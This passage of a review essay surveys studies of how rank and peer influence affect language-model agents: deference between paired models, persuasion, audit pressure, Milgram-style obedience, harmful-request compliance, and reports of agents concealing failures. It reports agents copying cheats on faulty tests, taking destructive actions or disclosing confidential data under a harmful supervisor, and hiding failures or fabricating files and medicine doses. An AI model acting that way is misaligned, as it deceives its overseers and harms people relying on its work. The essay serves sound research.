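*Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Emilio Barkett's master's thesis, whose credentials pilot was described earlier, adapts this experiment to pairs of models. In the ranked pairs, the prompts make one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee". Both models read the same film review and rate its sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive). Each is then told who its partner is, shown both ratings and asked for a final one. The last prompt, like Berger's instructions, includes a statement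 that considering a partner's judgement is legitimate and valuable. A model counts as deferring if it moves its rating by more than 0.01 towards its partner's first rating. Each review is given to two fresh copies, so no pair has a history of earlier reviews.

Barkett used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and the older, weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each member of a pair deferred.

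| Pair | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, senior and junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, equals | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano as senior, GPT-3.5 Turbo as junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, equals | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo, nothing about rank | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano as junior, GPT-3.5 Turbo as senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

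Giving two copies of the same model different ranks produced the 35-point gap already mentioned, while copies of equal rank differed by less than 2 points. In the mixed pairs, both models deferred about 75% of the time, except when the prompts made GPT-4.1 nano, the stronger model, the senior.

The thesis's methods chapter twice gives 50 trials per condition, but its results list 497 to 499, or 2,989 across all conditions. The confidence intervals fit the larger figure, so the smaller one is probably left over from an earlier plan.

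Unlike Berger's design, the thesis uses ranks that are relevant to the task, which limits the comparison with people. A senior expert in rating reviews ought to be good at it, so deferring to them is sensible, whereas deferring to an officer about rectangles is not. Barkett concludes that models, unlike people, don't carry prestige over from one field to another, but the experiment didn't test this because none of its conditions used an irrelevant rank.

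### Can the models sense each other's ability?

Barkett's explanation for the mixed pairs is that the models have some implicit sense of which one is more capable, and that a title can't override it. That would be surprising, because a model is given only a single number from its partner's work, such as 0.73.

The stronger model's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation. With no information about rank, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way to each other equally often. If they had detected which was stronger, GPT-4.1 nano should have given way less. The statistical test behind the claim is also weak. It compares GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate in a mixed pair (77.9%) with the rate of a different model, GPT-4.1 nano, when paired with a copy of itself (44.1%), and one model may give way more readily in general.

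A more mundane explanation is that two copies of the same model have fewer chances to defer, because they presumably start with the same rating more often than two different models do. If both copies rate a review at 0.9, neither can move towards the other, but the trial still counts as one in which nobody deferred. Berger's measure avoided this problem because it covered only what people did after a disagreement. The thesis doesn't report how often partners agreed at the start or exclude those trials.

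Its confidence intervals suggest that this is what happened. For a yes-or-no outcome in pairs, the standard error of the gap between the two partners is

√((*d* − *g*²) / *n*),

where *g* is the gap, *n* is the number of trials and *d* is the share of trials in which exactly one partner moved. For the equal copies, the gap was 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.0, which implies a standard error of about 0.66 points. With 497 trials, *d* comes out at about 2%. So in all but about 11 trials, either both copies moved or neither did. (If each copy had made up its mind independently, the interval would have stretched about 6 points either side.) The same calculation gives about 3% for the equal mixed pair.

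When both partners kept their positions, it was probably because they already agreed. If so, these models give way in almost every disagreement, whoever the partner is, and the mixed pairs deferred more often only because they disagreed more often. The only exception is GPT-4.1 nano in the senior role, which deferred about 41% as often as its junior partner when the partner was a copy of itself, and 48% as often when the partner was GPT-3.5 Turbo. Being senior made almost no difference to how often GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred.

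This reading also casts doubt on half of the rank effect. The juniors' rate was 15 points above that of equals, but the difference may not reflect extra deference. The models received their role prompts before they gave their first ratings. Two equals received the same prompt, while a senior and a junior received different ones, which could have made them disagree more often. The junior may then have had more chances to give way without being any more willing to do so. This problem doesn't affect the gap between senior and junior, because both partners in a trial face the same disagreement.

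Barkett logged every response, so counting the first-round ties would settle the matter. Even then, the experiment couldn't show whether juniors concede more than equals do. If equals already move in nearly every disagreement, juniors can't move much more often. They could move further, but the measure doesn't include how far they move.

### Seniors who hold their ground

*Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) found the same stubbornness in longer conversations. The researchers had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better, a question that seldom has a correct answer. One agent played the "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles, such as judge, mentor or specialist. The agents alternated for twelve turns, and the researchers tracked how often the General Public's choice matched the one its partner had made after first speaking.

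Agreement usually rose by the fourth turn and then changed little. Choi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the titled agents, which kept their positions while the General Public was flexible. When a titled GPT-4o agent declared the two texts equally good, the General Public didn't adopt that view. But no conversation paired two General Public agents, and two equals who talk for twelve turns may also come to agree.

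The nine titles cover three sources of influence: formal position (judge, foreman, management), personal respect (supervisor, leader, mentor) and expertise (specialist, expert, attorney). The team concludes that respect and expertise sway the other agent more than formal position does, which would mean that status counts for more than power. Its table supports this for GPT-4o, whose agreement on one of the two sets of texts rose by an average of 1.6 points for formal positions, 8.4 for respected figures and 7.9 for experts. For DeepSeek R1, the other model, the average rise was between 8 and 12 points for all three kinds, in no consistent order. Some formal titles also had less room to gain. For example, the General Public already agreed with GPT-4o's judge 86% of the time before the judge spoke.

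### Persuading the boss

Vijjini and colleagues also used their job pairs to test persuasion. Each conversation began with two turns from a collection of persuasive dialogues. In one opening, the persuader defends spending on space exploration, and the partner objects that the money does not directly address poverty or climate change. The agents then continued the conversation on their own. The senior agent was the persuader in half of the conversations, and the junior agent in the other half. GPT-5 read each conversation and judged whether the persuader had convinced the partner.

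Senior persuaders succeeded more often than junior ones in all six models. With Qwen 2.5 7B, senior persuaders succeeded in 30.9% of conversations and junior persuaders in 25.0%. The gaps in the other models ranged from 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points.

Vijjini and colleagues suggest that larger models may be less swayed by rank, since Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest gap. But senior persuaders' success rate with this model is 18.5% in their main table and 22.5% after five turns in an appendix table, which would raise the gap from 1.6 points to 5.6. The two tables match exactly for the three smaller models, while GPT-4.1's gap also differs, at 3.7 points in one and 6.4 in the other. The claim about size deserves little weight until someone explains these differences.

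The LLM judge, GPT-5, is another source of doubt. Human annotators reviewed 50 persuasion conversations from each of three models and agreed with GPT-5's verdict in 84% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 82% for a Gemma model and 74% for Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 80%. (The paper's text gives 83%, but its table assigns that figure to a different task.) Agreement fell to 65% when the judge had to distinguish partial from full persuasion, so the team merged the two categories. Nobody checked the verdicts on the GPT models' conversations, which included some of GPT-5's own.

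The judge's error rate of 26% is large compared with a gap of 6 points. If the judge had wrongly counted 26% of Qwen's unconvinced agents as convinced, it would have reported a success rate of 26% even if no agent had changed its mind. It actually reported 25.0% for junior persuaders. The judge may instead have mostly counted convinced agents as unconvinced, and errors unrelated to rank would shrink a real gap, not create one. But a junior agent that politely tells its boss "that's a good point" might look more convinced than it is, and such errors could produce the whole gap.

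Authority bias means giving a statement extra weight because of the speaker's rank, whatever its merit. The persuasion test couldn't isolate this bias, even with a perfect judge. Senior persuaders always faced junior listeners, and junior persuaders always faced senior ones. The higher success rate of senior persuaders could come from their authority, or from senior listeners being harder to persuade, as Barkett's results suggest. Pairs of equals might have separated the two explanations, but the test had none. The arguments also varied after the opening, so senior persuaders may have argued better or at greater length.

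Authority bias is also hard to remove by instruction. When the team gave the models a definition of the bias and asked them to avoid it, GPT-5 became almost impossible to persuade, giving way to juniors in 1.6% of conversations and to seniors in 1.8%. A model without the bias would still change its mind sometimes, equally often for seniors and juniors.

### One listener, four challengers

The cleanest comparison of superiors and equals comes from an accounting study. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) cast models as a senior associate at an audit firm, which is a mid-level job despite its name. The models had to estimate how much a fictional manufacturer should set aside for something like unpaid bills or warranty claims. In every case, the manufacturer's management had recorded a lower figure than the audit team expected.

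After the agent gave its estimate, it received a message saying that the estimate was too high or too low and asking it to reconsider, with no new information. The message came from the engagement partner (the agent's superior), a fellow senior associate, a senior associate from another firm who was reviewing the work, or the client's chief financial officer. A neutral message, which only asked the agent to confirm or revise its figure, showed how much estimates drift without a challenge. The agent's rank never changed and the wording of the challenge hardly did, so any difference between its responses to the partner and to the fellow associate must come from who was speaking.

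Wang tested twelve settings, each one model at one level of reasoning effort. The table covers seven of them and gives the share of estimates that changed, with both directions of challenge combined.

| Model | Partner | Colleague of equal rank | Outside reviewer of equal rank | Client's finance chief | Neutral message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-6 Sol (low effort) | 18% | 11% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
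| GPT-6 Luna | 56% | 18% | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28% | 24% | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3% | 11% | 0% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 68% | 72% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 31B (no reasoning) | 100% | 75% | 97% | 3% | 0% |

Rank had a very large effect on Sonnet. It changed its estimate in 63 of 72 trials in response to the partner, but in only two in response to the colleague, which was fewer than with the neutral message. Opus, from the same company, responded almost equally to the partner and the colleague. The partner moved the estimate significantly further than the colleague in six of the twelve settings, or in five after correcting for the number of tests.

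Wang emphasises that colleagues had as much influence as partners in most of the GPT-6 settings and in Opus. That may slightly understate the effect of rank, because partners had a larger average effect in all twelve settings. The settings include several versions of the same models, so they aren't twelve independent tests, but chance alone would be unlikely to favour partners every time.

The other two challengers show that a senior title isn't enough to make models give way. Most models ignored the client's chief financial officer, who outranks any associate. The outside reviewer, who worked at another firm and had no authority over the agent, moved estimates about as much as the colleague did, and significantly more in three settings. Wang concludes that models distinguish between people with a stake in the outcome, like the chief financial officer, who benefits from a lower figure, and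 people without one, like the reviewer.

Reminding the agent of the partner's power didn't help the partner either. In one version, the partner added that promotions were near and that the agent was the front runner, and Sonnet's average movement fell from 25% to 2% of the distance between management's figure and the audit team's. An irrelevant remark about a meeting also reduced it, to 10%, so part of the drop came from adding any sentence. Across all settings, including the finance chief's job offer, such hints reduced movement by 5.8 points compared with an irrelevant remark. Many agents called the hint a threat to their independence, as auditors are trained to do. But the hints also praised the agent's work, which may have made it more confident in its figure.

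Human auditors seem to behave differently. Wang compares the models with earlier studies, mainly a 2001 experiment by Lord and DeZoort. In it, pressure from a superior made auditors more willing to approve a materially misstated balance, while pressure from peers made no significant difference. Human auditors also yield somewhat to clients, whereas the models changed their estimates for colleagues but mostly not for clients. The GPT-6 models and Opus seldom lowered an estimate that the partner called too high, and most of their changes came when the partner called it too low.

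These contrasts are at best suggestive, because no human took Wang's test. The human auditors in 2001 also faced milder peer pressure, since they only learned what their peers considered normal, whereas the models were directly asked to reconsider. People may well give way to such a request from a colleague too.

### How far equals can move each other

Other experiments show strong influence among speakers of equal rank. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a rule but go along with it because each believes the others accept it. Each simulated group had 20 agents, 16 of which had private reasons to oppose a policy, such as a homeowners' association's proposal to phase out petrol leaf blowers. Eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each of two rounds.

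In all eight models, most of the agents who were privately opposed and spoke in public did not object. This share ranged from 64% in GPT-4o mini to 94% in Kimi K2.7. One agent then openly admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone shared them. In seven of the models, this led to a clear shift towards open opposition in at most 26% of scenarios.

The scenarios had five levels of endorsement for the policy, from a few people mentioning it casually to an order from the top. Conformity did not rise with authority. It was highest for the casual mention (88%) and lowest at the next level up (80%). The differences were significant when YS pooled all 800 runs (p = .005), but not in six of the eight models taken separately.

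This is weaker evidence against a rank effect than it looks. The language model that wrote the scenarios was told to attach a social penalty to dissent at every level of authority, so even the casual mention came with pressure. Opponents were also prompted to share their thoughts "while fitting in". Conformity was already above 80%, so an order from the top could not raise it much. Each level also had its own set of scenarios, so the topic changed along with the authority, and the keyword search used to measure conformity counted neutral remarks as conforming. A better test would use the same scenario at every level, such as the leaf blower ban, and change only who wanted the ban.

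Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents working as equals. The agents were given programming problems with a faulty automatic test that no honest solution could pass. They were told not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted" there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

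The agents were equals and no boss had told them to cheat, but authority was still present because the "accepted" label came from the system that checked their work. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents who saw a cheat also cheated.

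Equals could also discourage each other from cheating. When the record carried no labels, a single warning from an honest teammate in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. The cheater's endorsement of the cheat in the same chat made no difference. A warning had much less effect once the system had labelled the cheat "accepted". In a direct comparison, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning when the cheat had that label, and 20% did when it had no label.

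Much of this influence probably has little to do with social standing, because a teammate's cheat shows agents how to pass a test that no honest attempt passes. When Vaid presented the same accepted code to agents as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 used it. All 84 agents who saw it as a teammate's used it, so the attribution had some effect, but most agents used the code without it.

Claude Opus 5.5 was again hard to move. In all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

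### When rank should matter

Psychologists distinguish between yielding to meet someone's expectations and yielding because that person's view is evidence about the world. Superiors and equals can both prompt either kind. Rank would then be one of several reasons for an agent to change its answer, and it should matter most when the others are missing. Vaid's agents could see a working method and YS's were instructed to fit in, so most of them yielded with no superior present. Wang's challengers gave no argument, so the agent had little to go on except their identity. In half of the settings, a superior moved the agent significantly further than an equal did.

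This can't explain everything, because Opus changed its estimate in about a quarter of trials for both the partner and the colleague, which left plenty of room for the partner to have more influence. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, barely changed its estimate for anyone. Some models seem to give little weight to rank itself, and the experiments don't show what in their training causes this.

A better experiment would vary the ranks of speaker and listener separately. A trainee, an associate and a partner could each hear the same sentence from someone below them, an equal and someone above. The experimenter would count only cases that begin with a disagreement, and record whether each agent changes its position and by how much. Half of the messages would include a good argument. If models use rank as a substitute for missing reasons, the gap between how much they give way to superiors and to equals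 should shrink when the message includes an argument. If they treat a superior's opinion as an instruction, the argument should make little difference to the gap. People could take the same test, so that the models' results could be compared with theirs.

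## Do models in junior roles obey harmful orders and report honestly?

A junior auditor who changes an estimate at a partner's request may have decided that the partner is right. But people also sometimes carry out orders that they think are wrong. The most famous evidence of this comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments more than sixty years ago, which several teams have tried to repeat with language models.

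### Forty volunteers at Yale

In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram published an experiment with 40 men aged 20 to 50, who thought they were in a study of memory and learning. Each sat at a panel of 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. An experimenter told him to give a "learner" in another room a stronger shock after every wrong answer. The learner was an actor and felt nothing, but each volunteer had received a real sample shock of 45 volts. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used set phrases such as "The experiment requires that you continue."

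*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that all 40 of Milgram's volunteers went up to 300 volts and 26 continued to 450. Of the 14 who stopped, nine did so at or just after 300 volts, when the learner began to pound on the wall. With so few volunteers, the 65% obedience rate has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, but Milgram repeated the result at least three times. Researchers who re-examined the data for Scientific American also found 20 replications from around the world, some quite loose, and concluded that Milgram's findings still stand.

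The reasons people continued are less settled. Milgram suspected that obedience might be "a prepotent impulse overriding training in ethics, sympathy, and moral conduct". The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have since argued that the volunteers identified with the scientific work and willingly followed the man who led it. Two of Milgram's own variations show that obedience depends on who gives the orders and on what peers do. Only 4 of 20 people went to the end when an apparently ordinary participant proposed the rising shocks, and only 4 of 40 did when the experimenter gave the orders but two fellow "teachers" refused to go on.

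The first variation matters most for research on rank. If an authority gives all the orders in a simulation, we can tell whether a model obeys, but not whether it obeys because of rank.

### Stories about Mr. Lopez

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, ran an early version of Milgram's obedience experiment on a now-obsolete GPT-3 model. They gave the model a written record about a volunteer such as "Mr. Lopez", and it wrote what Mr. Lopez did next instead of playing the volunteer itself. A program supplied the learner's and experimenter's parts from fixed text, including up to four demands to continue at each step. The same model then judged whether Mr. Lopez had given the shock, refused it or ended the experiment.

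The simulated volunteer continued to the end in 75 of 100 runs, each with a different name. That is 10 percentage points above the human rate, a gap that chance could easily produce in samples of this size. Those who stopped did so at a similar point to the human volunteers, with 23 of the 25 stopping after the 300-volt shock. In one run, the volunteer pressed a red stop button that the model had made up.

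Milgram's experiment was almost certainly in the model's training data, so Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario. In it, volunteers believed they were testing which voices keep a driver awake, and the experimenter told them to "submerge" the driver after each dangerous mistake. Again 75 of 100 continued to the end. Many of those who stopped did so after the 20th submersion, when the driver gave up driving and honked the horn, or after the 22nd, when the driver fell silent.

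The new scenario shows that the model wasn't just repeating memorized sentences about volts. But the scenario still follows the plot of Milgram's experiment, with the victim protesting at the same step, and the team acknowledges the resemblance. The model was also predicting what a person would do, not responding to an order itself.

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, reused this set-up to test whether personality affects models as it affects people. They compared the models with people in a 2015 study by Laurent Bègue's team, in which more agreeable and more conscientious people gave stronger shocks. They ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B 50 times with each personality.

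Agreeableness had the opposite effect in all three models. GPT-4o's teachers stopped at stage 5.5 on average when the prompt made them as agreeable as possible, at 29.4 when it gave them no personality, and at 33.9 when it made them as disagreeable as possible. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. Zakazov and colleagues concluded that the models did not behave according to the personalities in their prompts.

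The result for agreeableness may come from an ambiguity in the word. A teacher in Milgram's laboratory can be agreeable to the experimenter or to the learner, who want opposite things. The models' agreeable teachers apologised to the learner and worried about the learner's health, so the models apparently took "agreeable" to mean "kind". That is a reasonable reading, but agreeable people under orders seem to oblige the experimenter instead.

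The choice of models also affects what the study can show about obedience. The team dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept apologising and saying that it couldn't pretend. This makes sense in a study of personality, since there was no behaviour to compare, but in a study of obedience it would exclude the most disobedient model.

### Newer models at the shock panel

*Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tested eleven models under eight conditions, with 30 trials per model in each condition (2,640 in total). Most models reached or came close to the final shock before refusing, although their behaviour varied considerably.

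The Israeli news outlet Calcalist reports a similar result from a team that includes Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa. The team tested ChatGPT, Gemini and other models, and nearly 80% gave a simulated lethal shock, although the models later judged this immoral. The figure is hard to compare with Milgram's 65%, because it could mean that about 80% of the models always obey or that every model obeys about 80% of the time.

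Ben-Zion told Calcalist the surprise was that AI "understood, and still obeyed". Milgram's volunteers showed a similar mismatch between judgement and action when they continued while visibly distressed. In Deng and Mihalcea's study, the mismatch was milder. Several models could describe how leaders talk but didn't talk that way when playing leaders.

A bigger problem is that the volunteers believed the shocks were real, whereas a model's shock is a few words in a transcript. The set-up is also one of the most famous in psychology. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that the model gpt-oss-120B never gave in to a wrong majority in a well-known test of conformity, but gave in 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. A model that goes to 450 volts may be obeying, or it may be reproducing a result it already knows.

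Some studies use Milgram's name but share little else with his experiment. *CoBRA* (2025), a system for setting the biases of simulated people, includes a "Milgram" test with prompts of the form "According to [an authority], [a statement]". The test measures whether a model believes the statement, and it involves no orders or harm to anyone.

### Unsafe requests from above and below

Asking a model for harmful text avoids the problem of imaginary shocks, because any harmful text the model writes is real. Vijjini and colleagues ran such a test with their pairs of jobs. One agent asked the other for something from Do-Not-Answer, a public collection of prompts that models should refuse. GPT-5 then judged whether the second agent complied. The requester was the senior partner in one condition and the junior partner in the other.

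The table gives the share of requests that met with compliance. The last column is a calculation of how many conversations each condition would need for the gap to be statistically significant. For two independent samples of *n* conversations, a gap *d* between rates with average p̄ is significant at the usual 5% level if

*n* ≥ 1.96² × 2p̄(1 − p̄) / *d*².

| Model | Junior asks | Senior asks | Gap (points) | Conversations needed per condition |
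|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 | 940 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 | 410 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 | 1,110 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 | 1,410 |
| Phi | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 | 1,010 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 | 590 |

The paper doesn't give the number of conversations for this test. Do-Not-Answer contains 939 prompts. If the team used each one once per condition, the gaps for GPT-4.1 and Qwen would be statistically significant, the gap for GPT-5 would be borderline, and the other three would not be significant. Comparing the two replies to each prompt would make the test more sensitive. All six gaps are in the same direction, though the six models aren't independent tests.

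Other tables in the paper give different figures. In a comparison of model sizes, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 5.5% of requests from juniors and 7.3% of those from seniors. This halves its gap and would raise the number of conversations needed to about 1,420. Llama 3.1 70B's gap also halves, because its rate for senior requests falls from 7.9% to 6.9%. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model in the same comparison complied slightly less with seniors (2.2%) than with juniors (2.4%).

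Most of the compliance was also partial. After five turns, GPT-5 had complied with 7.6% of senior requests, 5.6% partially and 2.0% fully. Partial compliance includes replies that mostly refuse but give a hint. GPT-5 complied fully with 1.4% of junior requests, so the gap in full compliance was 0.6 points.

The judge's errors add more uncertainty. Human annotators checked 50 of Llama 3.1 8B's conversations and disagreed with the judge about 16% of them. The judge had found compliance in about 8% of that model's conversations, averaged over the two conditions. If the 50 were typical, the judge missed compliance in at least another 8% or so, because false findings of compliance could explain at most half of the disagreements. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 8% to 24%.

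Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* summed up the study by saying that AI agents "seem to obey authority". But the study, like the persuasion test, had no pairs of equals, so the results could also mean that the seniors were unusually willing to say no to their staff.

Some of the requests are also mild, which further limits the test. The paper's example is a request for a dirty joke. A teacher who tells the principal a dirty joke has shown bad taste, while Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting a man who had stopped answering. The paper doesn't break down its results by severity, and overall compliance rates were below 12%, so the agents could have refused every dangerous request and complied only with mild ones. Nobody has put the same requests to people in these jobs, and a real teacher might well comply with a mild one more than 7% of the time.

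Instructions in the prompt changed GPT-5's behaviour far more than rank did. When the prompt defined harmful compliance and asked for none, the model complied with 0.2% of requests from juniors and 0.3% of those from seniors. When the prompt asked for a high degree of harmful compliance, the rates were 5.1% and 7.2%. Llama 3.1 8B still complied with 6.8% of requests from seniors when the prompt asked for none.

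A user can also claim authority without any role prompt. A preliminary study by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), *Call Me A Jerk*, found that classic persuasion techniques, including authority, made models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse. Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), used 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion techniques raised compliance there too, although all three models reason before they answer.

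### A bad boss at work

Agents that use tools can take unsafe actions as well as write objectionable text. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) put a worker agent in a closed test environment with files, databases, money and confidential information. Each of the 210 tasks contained an opportunity to do something unsafe. A simulated user played the supervisor, other agents played the colleagues, and the worker had long-term memory of earlier events.

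The team could make each of these influences protective, neutral or harmful. A protective supervisor insisted on approvals and on steps the worker could undo. A harmful one pressed for immediate results and asked the worker to skip checks, reveal restricted material or run risky operations. Harmful colleagues treated such shortcuts as normal. Harmful memories recorded grievances or times the worker had acted before asking.

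Luo and colleagues ran 16 combinations of these conditions on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. LLM judges read the full record of each run and checked for unauthorized disclosure of information, destructive operations and deficient work. When all the influences were neutral, 26.7% of runs had at least one of these problems. The rate was about 15% with a protective supervisor and about 57% with a harmful one. The table shows how many percentage points the rate rose when one influence changed from protective to harmful and the others stayed neutral.

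| Influence that changed | Unauthorised disclosure | Destructive operation | Deficient work | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 46.8 | 45.9 | 34.7 | 42.7 |
| Colleagues | 21.4 | 47.5 | 34.1 | 39.8 |
| Memory | 36.8 | 36.6 | 33.4 | 33.5 |

These effects were much larger than those in the harmful-request test and went in the same direction in all six models, but their size varied a great deal. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 30.0% in the neutral condition to 74.8% with a harmful supervisor, while the rate for Tencent's HY-3 rose from 12.9% to 21.4%.

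These results do not isolate the effect of rank, however, because the harmful supervisor both outranked the worker and gave it bad instructions, and no condition had a colleague send exactly the same instructions. Colleagues, who had no power over the worker, raised the overall rate almost as much as the supervisor did, and they raised the rate of destructive operations slightly more than the supervisor did.

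Disclosure is the exception, since supervisors had more than twice the effect of colleagues. Authority could explain this, because a worker might reasonably assume that a boss can approve the release of a document and a colleague can't. But the supervisors' and colleagues' messages also differed in other ways, so it would take a better experiment to tell whether rank caused the difference.

Luo and colleagues compare the supervisor effect with the finding that employees of abusive bosses are more likely to damage the organisation. The comparison is loose, because those employees are retaliating against the boss, and Luo and colleagues themselves say that agents feel no injustice and bear no grudges. The agents were largely doing what the boss asked, so Milgram's experiment is the closer human parallel.

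Colleagues' opposition had less effect on the models than on Milgram's volunteers. When two colleagues refused to continue, obedience among the volunteers fell from 65% to 10%. When Luo et al. set protective colleagues against a harmful supervisor in Workerville, the rate of unsafe runs fell only from about 57% to 52%, and it fell in just three of the six models. But these protective colleagues could only send messages, whereas Milgram's volunteers watched two people get up and stop.

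Some combinations of influences had effects that no theory of obedience predicts. Unauthorised disclosure rose from 16.5% with no harmful influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three. Adding a protective supervisor and protective colleagues to a harmful memory raised the overall rate by 14.5 points, in all six models. Luo and colleagues suggest that a third harmful influence may be redundant or may conflict with the others, but they don't settle on a mechanism. Until someone explains these results, it would be unwise to assume that a protective supervisor makes an agent safer in every setting.

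### Failures that agents don't report

A subordinate can also do harm by not reporting a failure. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that the models could not complete as asked, and checked whether they admitted it. The team describes the user as the superior and the agent as the subordinate, and calls it "agentic upward deception" when the agent hides the failure.

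Their definition compares two verdicts on the same task. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the full record of what the agent did and *R* its final report. The function Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

which is possible only if the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so an agent that mistook its failure for a success would also meet it.

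There were five kinds of obstacle. The table shows how often the agents concealed each one, on average and at the extremes.

| Obstacle | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one sits beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
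| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download doesn't exist | 58.4% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

The paper gives the last average as 60.7%, but its figures for the 11 models average 58.4%. The third row counts only agents that used the similar file without saying so.

Some agents did more than stay silent. When the file didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in about 45% of cases. In other runs, the agent's log showed that it had found no dose for a medicine, but the agent reported a specific dose anyway. Such cases are hard to explain as honest mistakes.

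### Fear of the boss, or ordinary overclaiming?

People do distort what they tell their superiors. Guo and colleagues cite research going back to 1973 on employees who hide problems to protect their image or avoid punishment, and the hierarchical mum effect described earlier is a form of this. None of that research gives a rate for comparable tasks, so we can't tell from it whether agents conceal more than people do. But an employee would normally have little reason to hide a broken file reader, since it is nobody's fault.

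Guo and colleagues didn't vary rank. Every request came from a user, who was never presented as a colleague or a trainee. They suggest two explanations for their results, neither of which involves rank: training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and an error message in the middle of a task is too weak a signal to make an agent stop.

Their follow-up tests on three models support this. Many tasks had required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to say "I couldn't open the file". Without that requirement, concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% in DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% in Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% in GLM-4.5. The user's standing was the same in both versions, so deference to a superior can't explain the drop, though it could still explain some of the remaining concealment.

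Overclaiming is therefore the better explanation for now. To show that rank contributes, an experimenter would have to give the same agent the same broken tool and vary only whether a manager or a colleague of equal rank is waiting for the result.

Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced concealment to 25.0% in DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, 30.0% in GLM-4.5 and 50.0% in Kimi K2. All the models in this study are now more than a year old. At least one newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, does better on a related task: it reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiment.

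## How do models behave when given power over others?

In most obedience experiments, the researchers scripted the boss's part, so the results show how a junior agent responds to a bad order, but not whether a model in charge would give one.

A model with power over others can abuse that power by hurting them or enriching itself at their expense. It can also supervise badly, for example by passing on a mistake it should have caught. Some results that look like these failures instead reflect the wording of the role, because the prompt asked for the behaviour or left the agent little else to do.

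### A guard and a prisoner

In the most famous experiment on people given sudden power, Philip Zimbardo's team at Stanford University had college students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison in 1971. The team ended the experiment when the guards began to abuse the prisoners. Zimbardo concluded that the roles and the setting had caused the abuse more than the students' characters had.

Critics dispute both the method and the conclusion of the Stanford prison experiment. Thibault Le Texier, who studied the experiment's archives, argued in 2019 that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. Haslam and Reicher, who reinterpreted Milgram's results, also think the guards were following leaders whose cause they shared. If the critics are right, the experiment shows little about how power affects people who act without direction.

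Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, borrowed the setting to study whether language model agents become persuasive or hostile in a strict hierarchy. They did not aim to replicate human behaviour, so the doubts about the original study matter less here.

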